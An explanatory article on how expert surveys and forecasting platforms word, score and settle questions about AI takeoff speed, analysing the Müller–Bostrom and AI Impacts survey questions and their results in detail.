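# How surveys and forecasting platforms word and settle questions about AI takeoff speed

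## What a takeoff question contains and how it is settled

In discussions of artificial intelligence, takeoff is the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that would happen. A takeoff question is about how fast AI capability, or its effects, would grow after AI reaches a stated level. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so much of what is treated as evidence about its speed consists of people's answers to such questions. Since 2012, researchers have surveyed AI scientists on the subject, and forecasting sites have invited the public to predict it or bet on it.

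In everyday terms, the takeoff question is "how long from human-level AI to superintelligence?" Two people who expect the same future can answer it differently because they define the terms differently. Suppose both expect AI to handle any desk job in 2030, to outdo the best human scientists in 2032, to do every job including plumbing and nursing in 2038, and to outperform all of humanity working together in 2045. One takes "human-level" to mean desk jobs and "superintelligence" to mean better than the best scientists, and answers two years. The other takes "human-level" to mean every job and "superintelligence" to mean better than all of humanity, and answers seven. Measuring from desk jobs to all of humanity gives fifteen years. Measuring from every job to the best scientists gives minus six, because superintelligence then comes before human-level AI.

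### The five parts

The writer of a takeoff question has to specify five things so that all respondents answer the same question. The first two are the *starting milestone*, the event that starts the clock, such as human-level AI, and the *end milestone*, the event that stops it, such as superintelligence. The next two are whether a system must be available to buy before it counts, and how much it may cost to run. A system might exist inside a laboratory a year before anyone can buy it, or do a job at ten times a human's wage, so leaving these conditions open makes the date of each milestone ambiguous by a year or more. The fifth is the quantity to be estimated, which is either an *interval* (the years between the milestones) or a *rate* (for example, how many times faster technology improves after the starting milestone than before it).

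Every takeoff question also has a *condition*, which the person answering should assume is true. Usually the condition is that the starting milestone happens. Questions often leave out other conditions that matter as much. For example, a forecaster might see a 40% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years if work continued freely, and a 50% chance that governments would stop the work for longer than that. She should answer 40% if the question rules out a government halt, but 20% if it doesn't mention one.

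The last part is the *person or source that decides* whether and when the milestones happened. This choice matters much more for a question about superintelligence than for one about tomorrow's temperature, because two reasonable judges could look at the same AI systems and disagree by years about when a milestone was reached.

### Three forms of answer

An answer can be a probability that the end milestone arrives within a fixed time, a distribution over possible durations, or a probability that some yes-or-no event happens. The distribution holds the most information. A small one, with invented numbers, looks like this:

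| Time from starting to end milestone | Probability | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 2 years | 20% | 20% |
| 2 to 10 years | 30% | 50% |
| 10 to 30 years | 25% | 75% |
| Over 30 years, or never | 25% | 100% |

The running total gives the answers to fixed-time questions, which are 20% within two years and 75% within thirty. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used this form in their survey of 2012–2013, with "within two years" as one of the windows. The median is ten years. The mean is undefined because "never" is not a length of time. A window that ends partway through a row needs an extra assumption. If the 30% is spread evenly over the eight years from two to ten, the probability within five years is 20% + 3/8 × 30%, or about 31%.

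The conversion can't be reversed, because someone who answers only "20% within two years" may put the other 80% on year three or on never.

A yes-or-no event usually comes with a calendar date, as in "Will superintelligence exist before January 1, 2040?", so the forecaster needs a view about when takeoff starts as well as how long it lasts. Suppose she thinks human-level AI is equally likely to arrive at the start of 2030 or at the start of 2038, and that the table holds in either case. Arrival in 2030 leaves ten years (50%) and arrival in 2038 leaves two (20%), so she answers with the average, 35%. A second forecaster is certain that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within months, and he puts 35% on human-level AI by the start of 2039 and the rest on dates after 2040. He also answers 35%, even though he expects an extremely fast takeoff and her median is ten years. A dated question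 about superintelligence is therefore weak evidence about takeoff speed unless the same people have also dated the starting milestone.

### Surveys and platforms

Survey researchers collect respondents' numbers and publish a summary, but nobody ever scores the answers. Respondents decide for themselves what the milestones mean and face no penalty for deciding carelessly. Because nobody has to score the answers, researchers can ask about anything, including events that no judge could confirm.

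A question on a forecasting platform has *resolution criteria*, the rules for what evidence settles it and who judges that evidence. It also has a closing date, after which nobody can change a forecast. Forecasters receive a score or a payout once the outcome is known.

Metaculus users give probabilities, or full distributions over dates and quantities, and the site scores these forecasts. The main forecast it displays is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, anyone can create a question. The creator normally resolves it by their own judgment, although moderators overturn resolutions in exceptional cases.

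Two other markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, take real money. If a share pays $1 when the event happens and nothing otherwise, a price of 20 cents implies a probability of about 20%. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If other users dispute two proposals in a row, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the answer. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* describes a simpler process, in which the company settles each contract using the rules and data source named in it. Kalshi's *Market FAQs* adds that the company's markets team finalises the result.

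A simple scoring rule can reward people for misreporting what they believe. One such rule would score users by the probability they gave to whatever happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a fair die: a user who believes the chance of a six is 17% would score 0.72 on average by reporting 17%, but 0.80 by reporting 5%. Metaculus instead uses the logarithm of the probability, so users score best on average by reporting what they believe. On its Baseline scale, a probability *p* on what happened scores 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), which gives 0 for 50% and 100 for certainty in the right outcome. Someone who believes 80% can expect +28 from reporting 80% and about +21 from reporting 90%.

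For a distribution, the score uses the density at the actual outcome instead of a probability. The distribution in the table above has a density of 0.10 per year over the first two years and 0.0375 per year from two to ten. Before the site's rescaling, it would score ln 0.10, or −2.3, if the interval turned out to be one year, and ln 0.0375, or −3.3, if it turned out to be five.

### Annulment

Annulment means closing a question without scoring it, for example because its condition was never met. Since April 2023, Metaculus has distinguished annulment from resolving a question as Ambiguous, which also leaves it unscored. Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous when they cannot establish what happened. They annul it when the facts are clear but the question is unclear, or when events have overturned one of its assumptions. Manifold's equivalent, a resolution of "N/A", returns everyone's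 stakes and takes back the profits of anyone who sold early, which can push a balance below zero.

Conditional questions are routinely annulled. Metaculus builds each one from a parent question and a child question. If the parent were "human-level AI before 2035?" and the child were "superintelligence before 2037?", users would forecast the child twice, once assuming the parent resolves Yes and once assuming it resolves No. If 2035 arrives without human-level AI, the site annuls the "if Yes" forecasts, which are the ones relevant to takeoff. A forecaster who gives human-level AI a 20% chance by 2035 can therefore see from the start that careful work on the "if Yes" forecast has an 80% chance of not counting.

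Unconditional questions are sometimes annulled too. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%. For the paper's own test, AI agents wrote 1,499 questions, all due to resolve within about three months. An expert checked 100 of them by hand and found three that needed annulling, each because the data had not appeared in the source named in the question (in one case because of a US government shutdown). A takeoff question may have to rely on a benchmark or a statistical series for thirty years. Metaculus acknowledges that good questions are harder to write the farther ahead they look, so the annulment rate for such questions is probably higher than 8%.

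Some questions can also resolve only one way. "Will superintelligence ever follow human-level AI?" can resolve Yes but never No, because it has no deadline. Metaculus warns that forecasters on such a question have a reason to lean towards Yes, since the realistic alternative is annulment. Manifold leaves markets unranked if they can never resolve or can resolve only one way, and its *Guidance for running a market* gives the example "Will all humans die by AI".

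### Waiting decades for the result

Suppose a takeoff market has sound criteria and will resolve in twenty years. A trader who can earn 5% a year elsewhere should pay no more than 38 cents today for a guaranteed dollar at resolution (1/1.05²⁰ ≈ 0.38). She therefore has no reason to push the price above 38 cents, however sure she is that the event will happen. The price of an unlikely event can instead stay too high. If the market stands at 10% and she believes 3%, she can buy "No" at 90 cents for an expected 97 cents in twenty years, but that returns less than 0.4% a year, so she will leave the price where it is.

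Page and Clemen (2013) derived this pattern from a model and confirmed it in a large set of market transactions. Prices were reasonably well calibrated close to expiry, but farther out they were too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones. This bias is a problem for takeoff questions, many of which concern events that most traders think unlikely. Manifold lends users play money against their open positions, partly interest-free, so they can place other bets while they wait for a question to settle, but the loans don't shorten the wait.

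Removing monetary rewards does not solve the problem, since *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) reports that reputation alone was enough to distort forecasts of when an event would happen. It considers ending all rewards and scoring for such forecasts, which would remove the distortion but also any means of checking accuracy, and concludes that any reward for them risks creating bad incentives. Intersubjective resolution shortens the wait by settling a question according to what a panel of people will say. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews one experiment in which a related method did about as well as scoring against the truth.

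Takeoff presumably happens once, if at all, so nobody can build a track record on it. Bosse and colleagues point out that it takes outcomes from many questions to tell a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poorly calibrated 60% one. If the true chance is 70%, the forecaster who said 60% has a 30% chance of getting the better score on any one question. Readers therefore have to judge takeoff forecasters by how they did on shorter-term, more ordinary questions.

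### Precision against relevance

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommends checking whether a clairvoyant could say definitively if the event happened, a test it credits to Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. One of its examples of a question that does not easily pass is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" The everyday takeoff question does not easily pass either, because a clairvoyant who could see 2045 perfectly would still have to ask what "human-level" meant.

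The suggested remedy is to replace the broad question with several narrow ones. A writer who wants to know whether the US will decline as a world power can ask whether it will lose first place in the IMF's GDP rankings, whether the dollar will stop being the top reserve currency, and whether public debt will pass 200% of GDP. These questions would settle fairly cleanly, but they could all resolve Yes while the US was still the most powerful country in the world. Takeoff questions have the same problem. Anyone can count the months between the first score of 90% on one named test and the first score of 90% on a harder one, but developers might reach both scores by training a system on similar problems, and the system might be of little use for anything else. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for technical forecasting questions, lists "trivial pathways" and "spurious resolutions"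 among the ways a question can miss the uncertainty its writer cared about. It also lists ambiguity, with "AGI" as an example.

Ordinary words can also make a question hard to settle. In 2016, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for less than $100. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts that, near the deadline, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as regularly selling something, and an arbiter had to decide.

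Longer criteria help up to a point. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* says that many Metaculus questions resolve ambiguously even after moderators review them, and that the site's long criteria make questions slower to write and harder to understand. Metaculus also rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, unless it judges them important enough. Establishing that an AI system is far better than humans across most fields would take much longer.

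The alternative is to word the question more loosely and trust a judge. Metaculus does this for a few questions that it thinks could be among its most consequential, where a Resolution Council of one or more named people picks the outcome that best fits the criteria. Manifold does it by default, with the market's author as judge. A judge can keep a question close to what people care about and refuse to count a freak technicality, but forecasters then have to predict the judge's decision as well as the technology. If traders see a 20% chance that something worth calling superintelligence arrives by the deadline, and think the market's author would accept the claim in only half of those cases, the price should be about 10%. A reader who knows nothing about the author will mistake that 10% for the traders' estimate of the chance that superintelligence arrives.

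## The 2012–2013 Müller and Bostrom survey

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers at Oxford, asked several hundred researchers a question about AI takeoff between November 2012 and May 2013. Müller and Bostrom say in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that they aimed to gauge perceptions, and they warn readers not to treat the results as well-founded predictions.

Their questionnaire began with a definition of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which had to be able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents chose from a list of research approaches that might lead to HLMI, then gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of its existing. The third question was the takeoff question. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to give the probability that within 2 years, and within 30 years,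 there would be "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". They picked each probability from a menu in steps of 1%, starting at 0%. (The online form had "any human" where the paper's main text has "every human". Presumably both mean that the machine must beat the best people.)

HLMI is therefore the starting milestone and the far more capable machine the end milestone. The question sets no conditions on whether either machine is for sale or what it costs to run. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* comes from a later series of surveys that adapted the question.

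### Who answered

Müller and Bostrom approached four groups. The first, PT-AI, had attended a 2011 conference Müller organised on the philosophy and theory of AI. They were mostly theorists, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. The second, AGI, had attended two Oxford conferences in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's. Most of them did technical work, and they believed the field should pursue general intelligence directly. The third, EETN, was the Greek association of AI researchers, and the fourth, TOP100, was the hundred most cited living authors in AI.

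| Group | Responses | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 10% | 75% |

The overall median of 75% is higher than the median in three of the four groups. AGI conference participants made up a fifth of the people invited but 42% of the responses, and they were by far the most confident that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. With equal response rates, the overall median would probably have been lower. The median of 50% among the most cited authors is a more relevant measure of what established AI researchers thought, although it rests on only 29 responses. The total of 170 also overstates the number of people who responded, because Müller and Bostrom counted anyone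 in two groups twice.

People who thought the subject was misguided had a reason not to reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents for answers, and three replied. Their answers didn't suggest that non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did, but three people are too few to settle the question. The published comparison also covers only the dates for HLMI, so it can't show whether non-respondents expected a slower takeoff.

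### What the mean and median show

The mean answer was 19% for the two-year window, above the median of 10%, and 62% for the thirty-year window, below the median of 75%.

Half the respondents put the probability of superintelligence within two years of HLMI at 10% or less. The mean was 19%, so the other half must have averaged at least 28%, and a good number of respondents therefore thought a very fast takeoff was a serious possibility. For the thirty-year horizon, half the answers were 75% or more. Since the mean was 62%, the other half averaged at most 49%, so many respondents doubted that superintelligence would follow HLMI even within thirty years.

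The standard deviation of the thirty-year answers was 35 percentage points. It would have been about 29 if the answers had been spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so more of them were towards the two ends of the scale than in an even spread. Respondents disagreed strongly, and few of them may have held a view close to the median of 75%.

### Reading the question term by term

Müller and Bostrom report that many more of the respondents' comments were about how hard it is to write good questions than about how hard it is to make predictions.

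One expert wrote back that they could not say what a "typical human" was, though Müller and Bostrom persuaded them to respond anyway. The phrase can be read in two ways. If it means a typical member of the population, who can't land an airliner or remove an appendix, a machine could meet the standard while doing those jobs very badly. If it means the typical pilot or surgeon, the standard is far higher. Under the first reading, takeoff starts earlier and includes all the progress from the level of an untrained person to that of the best professional. Under the second, much of that progress happens before takeoff starts.

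Müller and Bostrom write that it might have been better to specify "most" in the phrase "most professions", and to say whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. In an economy with 100 professions, the ten largest, such as driving, cleaning and nursing, might employ 60% of workers. A machine that could do only the other 90 would qualify as HLMI if one counts professions, but not if one counts workers, because those 90 professions employ only 40% of them.

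The end milestone also uses "most", so it is weaker than the usual idea of superintelligence. Bostrom's own definition, which the paper quotes, requires an intellect to greatly exceed human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The survey required this only in most professions, so a machine could qualify and still be worse than people at a large minority of jobs. Müller and Bostrom report the answers as probabilities of superintelligence, although the takeoff question did not contain that word. If respondents took the question literally, the figures are too high for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

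The phrase "greatly surpasses" is the most serious ambiguity for a question about speed, because respondents could not tell how much better the machine had to be, or in what respect. If computers double in speed every two years, the first HLMI to match the best humans could do the same work twice as fast two years later, without any improvement in its methods. A respondent who thinks double speed counts might therefore answer 90% for the two-year window while expecting only ordinary progress in hardware. Another respondent with the same expectations might require better work as well as faster work, and answer 5%.

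Many professions also leave little room to improve on good human work. A good bus driver arrives on time and doesn't crash, and it is hard to see how a far more intelligent driver could do much better. If most professions are like this, someone who judges performance without counting speed or cost could reasonably think machines are unlikely to greatly surpass humans in most professions within thirty years, yet expect them to transform science within one year. Low answers are therefore weak evidence that respondents expected slow progress.

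When Müller and Bostrom asked for the date of HLMI, they told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The takeoff question did not repeat this assumption. Some respondents may have carried it over, and others may have lowered their answers to allow for a war, a ban or a catastrophe after HLMI. They had some reason to lower them, since respondents on average put an 18% probability on HLMI having an "extremely bad" long-run impact, which the form described as existential catastrophe.

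Müller and Bostrom also coined HLMI to avoid terms associated with particular camps, including "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence". But their invitation to the most cited authors named Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*, so those respondents could guess what the takeoff question was about. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* cites Bostrom's own account of the survey, which says the question was about "human-level machine intelligence" instead, although he and Müller had set out to avoid the notion of a general human level.

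### From 75% to "in less than 30 years"

In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom write that experts expect systems to move on to superintelligence "in less than 30 years" after HLMI. This presents a median probability of 75% as a plain expectation, and it does not describe the most cited authors, whose median was 50%. The paper's conclusion is more careful and gives the two windows with their probabilities.

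"Expect" also misleads readers who take it to mean the average length of a takeoff. Someone who answers 10% and 75% gives a 25% probability to takeoffs longer than thirty years. If those takeoffs average 150 years, and the others fall evenly within their windows, the average length is 0.10 × 1 + 0.65 × 16 + 0.25 × 150, or 48 years.

The two windows also say almost nothing about when, between year 2 and year 30, the respondent thinks superintelligence would most likely arrive. Here are two people who would both have answered 10% and 75%:

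| | By year 2 | By year 5 | By year 25 | By year 30 | Median duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First respondent | 10% | 70% | 74% | 75% | about 4 years |
| Second respondent | 10% | 11% | 15% | 75% | about 28 years |

The first expects a fast takeoff and the second a slow one. A third window at five or ten years would have distinguished between them.

A constant yearly chance of superintelligence arriving fits most of the medians surprisingly well. If the chance is 10% in every two-year period, the chance over thirty years is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%, close to the overall median of 75%. For the AGI group, the same calculation starts from 15% and gives 91%, compared with an actual median of 90%. For the Greek group and the most cited authors, it starts from 5% and gives 54%, compared with actual medians of 55% and 50%. Only the PT-AI group is far off, with a calculated 79% and an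 actual median of 60%.

This would be surprising if most respondents had an intelligence explosion in mind, meaning a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Someone who thought a rapid explosion was likely but not certain would put a lot of probability on the first few years and less on each later year. The means do have that pattern, since at a constant yearly chance, 19% within two years would imply 96% within thirty, and the actual mean was 62%. But averaging people who expect a quick takeoff with people who expect a slow one produces the same pattern even if each person assumes a constant yearly chance. The fit to the medians could also be a coincidence of round numbers, because a group's two medians need not come from the same respondents.

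The missing part of the curve also affects Müller and Bostrom's conclusion that experts think superintelligence is likely "in a few decades". In the overall median estimates, HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and superintelligence had a 75% chance of following within thirty years. Together, these imply at least a 37.5% chance of superintelligence by 2070 (0.5 × 0.75), if takeoff speed doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives. The true figure is higher, because HLMI might arrive after 2040 and superintelligence might still follow by 2070. How much higher depends on the chance of takeoffs lasting five, ten or twenty years, which the survey did not ask about.

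### The earlier polls

Müller and Bostrom tried to make their questions comparable with four earlier polls. Two of these, from 1972 and 2006, were about the arrival of human-level ability, and the other two were more closely related to takeoff.

At a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 participants, most of whom worked in AI research. *How long until human-level AI?* (2011) reports that the participants disagreed strongly about when AI would reach various milestones and in what order. The median dates for an even chance of reaching each milestone were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass as human) and 2045 for Nobel-quality research.

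The interval between a machine with a child's schooling and one with a Nobel laureate's ability depends on which probability one uses. Subtracting the dates above gives 15 years. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a median date of 2020 for a 10% chance of each of the three milestones, which gives an interval of zero. The dates for a 90% chance were 2075 for the exam and 2100 for the research, which gives 25 years.

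Subtracting medians can also give an interval that none of the respondents expected. Suppose three people date the Turing test and Nobel-quality research as follows:

| | Turing test | Nobel-quality research | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person A | 2030 | 2045 | 15 years |
| Person B | 2040 | 2060 | 20 years |
| Person C | 2060 | 2030 | −30 years |
| Median | 2040 | 2045 | 15 years |

The median dates match those in the 2009 poll and are five years apart, but the median interval is 15 years. Person C is plausible. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine summary of the poll, quotes one participant who thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test would have to hide its mental superiority. The test was also ambiguous. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), some participants asked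 which version was meant, and the researchers told them to think of a one-hour conversation instead of a five-minute one, which a chatbot might pass by trickery.

The 2009 poll also had a fourth milestone, superhuman intelligence, which Müller and Bostrom leave out of their summary. Participants agreed that it would come last or at the same time as another milestone, so it is the part of the poll closest to a takeoff question. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a blog post about the magazine article, Elhefnawy (2010) reports that a significant percentage of participants answered "never", particularly for this milestone. An interval calculated from two median dates would not show that these participants expected no such transition.

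Anders Sandberg and Bostrom ran their poll two years later, at an Oxford conference on machine intelligence, and received 35 responses, a rate of about 41%. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a system that could replace humans in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. This standard is stricter than "most human professions" in that it covers nearly every mental task, but looser in that it excludes manual work. The median dates were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%.

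Sandberg and Bostrom did not ask how long it would take to get from human-level to superhuman AI. Only one of their eight questions used the phrase "beyond human-level", and it asked whether the consequences would be good or bad. They did invite respondents to name a milestone after which they would expect human-level AI within five years. The answers included rat-level intelligence, a full emulation of a dog's brain, a machine with a toddler's intelligence and an AI that could do AI research as well as a human, and one person wrote that the milestone had already passed.

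## The three intelligence explosion questions in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, adapted Müller and Bostrom's takeoff question for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI and added two more questions about an intelligence explosion. It ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time with researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals.

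AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept the term HLMI but defined it much more strictly than Müller and Bostrom, whose machine only had to do most professions as well as a typical human. In the survey, HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". One task, such as rewiring an old house, could therefore delay HLMI for years after machines had overtaken people at everything else.

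### The questions and the medians

In the *speed-up question*, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point. They gave the probability that, within two years and within thirty years of that point, the pace of "global technological improvement will dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" because of machine intelligence.

The *superintelligence question* has the same assumption and the same two windows. Its end milestone is "machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions", defined in brackets as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper".

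For the *feedback question*, respondents rated the chance that an argument is "broadly correct", choosing one of five bands from "quite unlikely (0-20%)" to "quite likely (81-100%)". According to the argument, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. Over a short period ("less than 5 years"), this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" (more than ten times).

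Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report these medians, with the number of answers in brackets:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed-up within 2 years | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Speed-up within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| Superintelligence within 2 years | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
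| Superintelligence within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |
| Feedback argument broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |

Four of the five medians are the same in all three years. AI Impacts says almost all the 2023 questions are identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so changes in wording did not keep the medians the same by offsetting changes in opinion.

A constant yearly chance doesn't fit the AI Impacts medians, though a constant yearly chance of superintelligence fitted most of Müller and Bostrom's. A 20% chance of a speed-up in every two-year period would give 96% within thirty years, but the median was 80%. For superintelligence, 10% per two-year period would give 79%, but the median was 60% at most. To match the thirty-year medians, the chance per two-year period has to drop by about half after the first two years, from 20% to 9% for the speed-up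 and from 10% to 6% for superintelligence. Someone who thinks an explosion will start soon after HLMI, if it starts at all, would answer this way. But a mix of people who expect fast and slow takeoffs could also produce this pattern, as with Müller and Bostrom's means.

### Who answered in each round

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts emailed authors from six publication venues, up from two in 2022, and offered them $50 each. It received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses. Each of the three takeoff questions got answers from only about a tenth of respondents. AI Impacts writes that it gave each participant one of the three, but the answers add up to only about 880, so roughly two thirds of respondents can't have answered any of them. The superintelligence question had fewer answers in 2023 than in 2022, even though the survey was almost four times as large.

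Many people in the earlier rounds must have answered more than one of the three questions, since the 352 respondents in 2016 gave about 670 answers. Researchers could therefore use those rounds to check whether people who expect a tenfold speed-up also expect superintelligence. If each participant saw only one question in 2023, researchers can only compare the answers of different random groups in that round.

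The sample is broader than Müller and Bostrom's but still skewed. AI Impacts found that authors with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person it contacted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists selection as a limitation of such surveys because researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential may be over-represented.

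Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes the fourth round. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2047 to 2042. Portfolio describes HLMI in the same terms as before but gives no answers to the three takeoff questions, so it doesn't show whether the medians held for a fourth time or whether AI Impacts changed the wording. AI Impacts' title for the 2024 results includes the phrase "sooner than we thought", which presumably refers to the arrival date. That date can change even if people expect the same takeoff speed.

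According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented in 2024, because these companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. This is a particular problem for questions about takeoff, since those researchers can best see how much AI already speeds up AI research.

### When the clock starts

Under "feasibility, not adoption", HLMI arrives once people could build it, whether or not anyone does. The two end milestones depend on what actually happens, because somebody has to build a vastly better machine and technology has to improve faster. Suppose HLMI becomes feasible in 2040, but a shortage of chips and factories means nobody builds it until 2043. If the two-year window starts in 2040, it closes before the first such machine exists.

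Elsewhere in the survey, Grace and colleagues defined a narrower task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year. Respondents who applied this definition to HLMI would have to allow for up to half of the two-year window passing before anyone had built the first machine. But the takeoff questions also use the word "exist" for HLMI, which suggests that somebody has already built it. Respondents who counted the two years from that point would have a reason to give a higher answer.

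Like Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, the AI Impacts surveys also told respondents to assume that science would continue without disruption when estimating HLMI's arrival date, but left this instruction out of the takeoff questions.

### Ten times faster than what?

The speed-up question doesn't specify a baseline. Suppose AI has made technology improve five times as fast as today by the time HLMI arrives, and twelve times as fast two years later. That is a more than tenfold increase over today's rate, but only a 2.4-fold increase over the rate at HLMI. The question asks whether the rate "will dramatically increase" within two years of HLMI, which suggests measuring from HLMI, but a respondent who pictures progress "ten times faster than now" would measure from today.

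The factor of ten is also only an example, so a respondent could count a tripling as dramatic. "Global technological improvement" has no agreed measure either. If the measure is growth in output per worker, a rise from 1% a year to 10% would change ordinary life enormously. If it is the number of new inventions, AI systems might produce ten times as many while most go unused. The 80% median for thirty years is still an estimate of large, fast change, but two respondents who both answered 80% may have expected very different economies.

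### A fall in price can count as superintelligence

Under the bracketed note in the superintelligence question, a machine can qualify by being "vastly cheaper" than people, without being much better at anything. Suppose that when HLMI arrives, a machine does an accountant's work for 90% of the accountant's pay, and its running costs halve every two years. After two years it costs 45% of the accountant's pay, which few people would call vastly cheaper. After thirty years it costs about 0.003%. If every profession were like this, superintelligence in the survey's sense would be almost certain within thirty years, even if the machines never got better at the work.

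The median for thirty years was only 50% or 60%. Some respondents may have thought about manual work, where costs could fall much more slowly. A robot plumber needs a body, a van and copper pipe as well as computing power, and if its costs halved every ten years, it would be only eight times cheaper after thirty. Because the milestone covers "all professions", its timing depends on the occupation where prices fall most slowly. Other respondents may have skipped the note and thought only about ability. AI Impacts did not ask about ability and price separately, so the answers can't show how many respondents interpreted the question each way.

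The note solves one problem with Müller and Bostrom's version, where jobs like bus driving leave little room to improve on good human work. Under the AI Impacts wording, driving the bus equally well for a hundredth of the cost would count. But the result no longer measures superintelligence in the usual sense. Respondents who took the note literally were estimating the chance that machines become vastly more capable *or* vastly cheaper. That can't be lower than the chance of the first alone, so their answers are too high for anyone who wants to know only about capability.

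In their text, Grace and colleagues loosely describe the question as being about AI that can "outperform humans across all professions" 2 and 20 years after HLMI. The 20 seems to be a slip, because their table and the question itself both use 30. They also leave out "vastly", which is more serious because machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people already outperform them across all professions. If the paraphrase were accurate, the right answer for both dates would be close to 100%.

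### From an argument to a prediction

Grace and colleagues' summary of the feedback question departs further from its wording. They write in a chart caption that since 2016 a majority of respondents have seen at least an "about even chance" of technological progress becoming more than ten times faster "within 5 years of HLMI being achieved", but AI Impacts never asked respondents for that probability.

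The argument that respondents judged depends on AI systems doing nearly all research and development, and doesn't mention HLMI. AI could reach that point well before machines can do every task. Suppose AI takes over nearly all research in 2035, technology is improving ten times faster by 2039, and HLMI arrives in 2045, when a machine can do the last manual job. If the pace stays the same after 2045, the argument was correct, even though there was no tenfold speed-up in the five years after HLMI. HLMI could also come first. It requires only that machines *could* do all research, and regulation or distrust might lead laboratories to keep human researchers in charge for years afterwards.

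The five years also mean different things in the argument, where they are the time the loop needs to produce its effect, and in the caption, where they start on the day HLMI arrives.

The caption also omits the word "could". Two respondents might both see a one-in-five chance that the loop would make progress ten times faster. One fully agrees that it *could* do so and chooses "quite likely (81-100%)". The other reads the argument as a forecast of what *would* happen and chooses "quite unlikely (0-20%)". "Broadly correct" is also ambiguous, because someone who expects AI to speed up research by only a factor of three could call the argument broadly right or broadly wrong.

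The claim of a majority is also weak. The 2016 figures here come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, and the 2023 figures from AI Impacts:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
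| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

The top three bands add up to 50% in 2016, after rounding, and 53% in 2023. With 299 answers, the 2023 figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the true share could be below half. The majority also depends on counting "about even" as support. In both years, only 29% of respondents thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be right, while 71% gave it an about even chance or worse.

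The median answer fell in the 41–60% band, which also makes opinion look more evenly balanced than it was. If answers were spread evenly within each band, the median would be about 40% in 2016 and 43% in 2023, at the bottom of that band.

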